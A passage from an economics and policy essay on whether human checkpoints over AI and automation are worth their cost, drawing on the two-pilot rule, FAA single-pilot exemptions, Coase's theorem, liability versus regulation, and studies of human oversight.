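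Some business stays within a regulator's reach even if the company moves. A company outside Utah that renews prescriptions for Utah patients still needs a pharmacy to fill them, and Article 22 covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. A country that confined advanced AI to giving advice could keep agents out of its own banks and hospitals, but it couldn't stop a foreign laboratory from building them. The disasters that advocates of such a rule fear would also cross borders.

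The person at the checkpoint should also contribute something. Doctors questioned some of Doctronic's renewals, which gives defenders of the signature some evidence. The testers in Anthropic's coding study caught so few dangerous commands that defenders of the approval prompt had no similar evidence. A useless rule can still survive if enough people earn their living from it, so this condition is a better guide to whether a friction deserves to last than to whether it will.

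### The second pilot

Aviation has had such a rule for much longer. Many airliners once carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Automation took over much of the engineer's work, and in 1981, despite objections from pilots' unions, a US presidential task force concluded that a crew of two was safe. Today's two-pilot minimum therefore already reflects one reduction that regulators accepted.

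European rules require two pilots on all commercial jet flights. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*, citing Reuters, reported in 2023 that Airbus and Dassault were pressing to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, and that some long flights could then carry two pilots instead of three or four.

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study of the idea commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), drew on interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments. In one simulated emergency, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport and corrected it only after the resting pilot came back and they reviewed the decision together. The second pilot also notices when the first falls ill. In an earlier simulation, this took 90 seconds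 on average, and sensors cannot yet match a colleague who sees sweating or odd behaviour and can ask about it. A pilot who has just woken may think poorly for up to 35 minutes, but a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet leaves only 15 to 30 seconds to put on a mask.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently show that the arrangement was as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls, which is a weaker finding than that it is dangerous. The study could not estimate how well some of the planned systems would work because manufacturers had not given the researchers details of them. But opponents did not have to show harm, because the industry had to show equal safety.

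The study also predicted no savings on crew unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours as well. Those limits therefore give the rule on crew numbers some protection, because they remove much of the reward for changing it.

EASA now wants evidence that new cockpit technology benefits ordinary two-pilot flights before it considers anything else. Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reports that the agency had planned to decide on reduced-crew operations in 2027. By September 2025 it had no timeline for changing the rules and did not foresee single-pilot flights within a decade, according to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*. The agency remains open to automation and is moving towards specific requirements for AI in the cockpit, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI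 in the Cockpit*.

Pilots' unions claim much of the credit for the delay. Francis (2025), in *RCO Update*, published by the American pilots' union ALPA, reports that 190 members of the House and 35 senators signed letters supporting the two-pilot standard, and that nobody submitted a paper proposing reduced crews to the latest assembly of the UN's aviation agency. EASA's doubts might have been enough to cause the delay without the campaign. Still, the rule has organised defenders who watch every committee where it might be weakened, and people wrongly refused insurance have nothing comparable. The manufacturers haven't given up on reduced crews. In December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation announced in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* that it was joining the campaign, and said some airlines supported the proposals.

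Private flying in the United States shows how exemptions can undermine a similar rule. In 1984 the Federal Aviation Administration began letting pilots fly alone in certain Cessna Citation jets that it had certified for two pilots. It reasoned that no data showed a loss of safety, that operators would save money, and that the flights would produce evidence for future rules. It later granted exemptions to training providers, which tested pilots and approved them to fly alone.

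The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) reports that a review forty years later found some records incomplete and others false. Of the 14 providers in one category, 13 lost their exemption or failed to get it extended. Jets flown by one pilot under these exemptions had accidents at about twice the rate of Citations certified for one pilot. That rate is per aircraft, not per hour flown, and both groups flew with a single pilot, so it doesn't show how many accidents a second pilot would have prevented.

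The FAA ended the exemptions in September 2026, which affected roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). Operators' groups asked to see the data (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*). Within a month the agency was open to restoring single-pilot flights in another way, with more training and perhaps changes to the aircraft (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

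The training providers had no further contact with the pilots who relied on their exemptions, so a pilot might not even learn that an exemption had lapsed. Utah avoided this problem with Doctronic, which both holds the exemption and runs the service. But the Citation exemptions also began as a source of evidence for later rules, and the FAA took four decades to act on what it learned.

### When outsiders bear the harm

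A friction can last without being worth its cost, so a regulator needs a reason to keep it. The usual reason is that removing it saves money for some people and hurts others. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Ronald Coase* (2023) gives the example of a paper mill that puts its waste in a river. Neither the mill nor its customers pay for the spoiled fishing. Economists call this an externality. Similarly, an insurer and its AI supplier may share the savings from faster refusals while patients bear the mistakes.

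Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected to the traditional remedy of taxing the mill. He argued that the harm is reciprocal, because protecting the river also imposes a cost on the mill. Suppose dumping saves the mill $10,000 a year and costs a brewery downstream $15,000. If the brewery has a right to clean water, permission to dump would cost the mill at least $15,000, which is more than dumping saves. If the mill has the right to dump, the brewery can pay it $12,000 to stop. The river stays clean in both cases, and the legal right affects only who pays.

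Medema (2020) gives the exact statement of the Coase theorem, which economists later drew from this argument. If the parties are rational and bargaining costs nothing, they will reach an efficient result whoever holds the rights at the start. Coase had not set out to offer a theorem and did not think this the article's central point. He wanted economists to study what happens when bargaining is costly, as it usually is. If the $15,000 of harm falls on 15,000 households at $1 each, none of them will organise the payment to the mill. A patient would have even more trouble paying an insurer to check its software properly, because the patient doesn't know which refusals are wrong.

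Critics point out that talks can collapse even between two parties who would both gain from a deal, because each can hide what it is worth to them. The stronger claim, that the outcome will be the same whoever starts with the rights, needs further assumptions, including that wealth doesn't limit the value people can express for something. A poor patient could offer an insurer very little for a careful review, but might demand a large sum to give up a right to one. So in health insurance, who starts with the right can affect the outcome as well as who pays.

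### Liability, taxes, insurance or a checkpoint

Where bargaining fails, a government can make companies pay for harm afterwards, tax the risk, require insurance, or require the checkpoint itself. In an extension of the earlier example, ten companies each have $1 billion in assets and a checkpoint that costs $1 million a year. At two of them, removing the checkpoint adds a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a $50 billion disaster, an expected loss of $5 million a year. At the other eight, the added chance is 1 in a million, an expected loss of $50,000 a year.

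| Rule | Who keeps the checkpoint | Net gain to society per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability, limited in practice by assets | Nobody | $0 |
| Tax equal to each company's expected harm | The two risky companies | $8.0 million |
| Tax at the average expected harm | All ten | $0.4 million |
| Compulsory cover of $20 billion, priced by risk | The two risky companies | $8.0 million |
| Required checkpoint, carried out properly | All ten | $0.4 million |

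Liability fails here because a company can lose no more than its assets, which are a fiftieth of the harm. It works better for small, traceable harms. Air Canada could easily pay Jake Moffatt, and Moffatt knew whom to blame. Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability makes use of what companies know about their own risks, while regulation is better suited to harms that they couldn't pay for or that victims are unlikely to sue over.

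A tax has to reflect risks that may be impossible to measure. In the example, the regulator could underestimate the danger at the risky companies fivefold and still charge enough to make them indifferent. But if it can't tell the companies apart, it must charge them all the average, and the tax does no better than a universal checkpoint. A different objection, from Coase, is that if a factory pays for all the damage its smoke causes, its neighbours have no reason to consider the cost to the factory when they decide to live nearby. Users of an AI might likewise take less care if its developer paid for every loss.

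Compulsory insurance gives insurers a reason to find out whether the checkpoint works. If cover is fairly priced, removing the checkpoint raises a risky company's premium for $20 billion of cover by $2 million a year, and a safer company's by only $20,000. But insurers may refuse to sell that much cover for a disaster that has never happened. If all ten companies use the same model, one fault could also produce ten claims at once.

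The required checkpoint is wasteful at the eight safer companies, but the regulator can impose it without knowing any of the probabilities, as long as it knows the average danger is high enough. If staff click through it, almost all the benefit disappears. A sensible combination would require a checkpoint for irreversible actions that could do enormous harm, and leave refunds and late deliveries to liability.

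### Comparing a rule with what could replace it

Coase warned that regulators make mistakes too, so showing that a market works badly is not enough to justify a rule. Williamson turned a similar idea into a test he called remediableness. Under this test, economists should presume that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a better, feasible one and put it in place with a net gain after paying for the change.

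Utah's officials made this kind of comparison when they judged Doctronic against the rushed renewals many patients already get, rather than against the medical board's ideal. But batch approval by a doctor is also feasible and would keep nearly all of the saving. The case for removing the doctor therefore has to rest on the small additional saving, or on patients who have no doctor available.

The test does favour the status quo. Suppose an old review rule costs $10 million a year, a better one would cost $7 million, and switching would cost $20 million. Over five years the switch would save only $15 million, so the old rule passes the test, even though a country starting afresh would choose the better one. Some of that $20 million may be the cost of overcoming people who profit from the old rule, in which case their resistance makes the rule look more efficient. Williamson accepted that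 critics could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the obstacles to change were unfair.

With AI, timing affects which arrangement gets this advantage. A company that still employs claims reviewers can keep a checkpoint cheaply. Once it has let them go and rebuilt its systems, it has to hire and train people again to restore the checkpoint. A regulator that waits for proof of harm may therefore find the checkpoint much more expensive to restore, while one that acts early may be stuck with a rule that turns out to be useless.

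### Friction on purpose

Some legal scholars defend friction as a design tool. William McGeveran proposed in *The Law of Friction* (2013) that sharing an activity online should never be easier than doing it, so that an app wouldn't publish everything a person reads. Paul Ohm and Jonathan Frankle collected examples of deliberately slow technology in *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018). One is the stock exchange IEX, which sends orders through 38 miles of coiled cable. The cable delays orders by 350 millionths of a second, which stops the fastest traders from exploiting everyone else.

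That delay is relevant to Gwern's example of high-frequency trading, where a firm that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't. Waiting doesn't put a firm at a disadvantage when its competitors have to wait too, so a regulator can keep a slow step in a competitive market if it can impose the step on every firm.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list slowing a system down as one role a person can have, separate from correcting its errors. They complain that lawmakers often add a human without deciding which role they want. The choice affects cost because a timer or a daily cap can slow an AI more cheaply than a doctor can. Tomašev and colleagues would put some of the friction inside the agent, which would question an instruction or ask for human verification when a request broke no rule but was ambiguous in context. This might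 interrupt people less often than approval prompts did, but users would again depend on the developer to decide when they should be asked.

Cass Sunstein's *Sludge and Ordeals* (2019) describes how forms and waiting times keep people, often the poor and the sick, from benefits they are entitled to. Sunstein accepts that some of this friction is useful and wants agencies to audit it. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, and that their presence makes faulty software look acceptable. A doctor whose name goes on a refusal after 1.2 seconds is in what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where the overseer takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

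Green would require an agency to show beforehand that an algorithm suits the task and that people can oversee it in practice. EASA takes a similar approach to reduced crews. This demanding standard can delay useful systems for years, but it doesn't depend on a tired reviewer noticing a rare bad case.

### Outside the cost comparison

Make-or-buy theory developed around industries where the costs of each arrangement changed slowly. A company could study its suppliers for a year and still act on the results. AI can change faster than the rules about it. The errors that justified a checkpoint may be gone before the rule takes effect, and new abilities may create risks that regulators never considered. Rules with review dates and measured error rates would work better than fixed ones, but someone has to keep paying for the measurements.

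Habit makes people depart from the theory's predictions in both directions. Some keep doing steps by hand after AI has become cheaper, and others keep approving an agent's actions after they have stopped reading them. Neither group compares costs case by case, so a default setting can change their behaviour even when it changes no cost the theory counts.

The hand-over inequality also has no term for wanting to decide. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz found that participants in an experiment would give up more money to keep control of a decision than that control earned them. Someone may enjoy choosing a coat, or think it wrong for a machine to refuse a neighbour's loan, however accurate the machine is. The enjoyment is easy to add as a benefit of doing the step oneself. The objection to the machine concerns what people owe each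 other, and a price would not capture that.

Rivalry between states is the hardest omission to repair. Two governments may both want a person to approve every use of a weapon, yet each may remove that person for fear that the other will do so first. Williamson's safeguards depend on parties wanting to keep trading with each other, whereas military rivals may gain from each other's losses. Inspectors can count the pilots on an airliner's crew list, but they would struggle to confirm that the software in a foreign missile still requires human approval. No regulator has the authority to impose the same delay on both governments.
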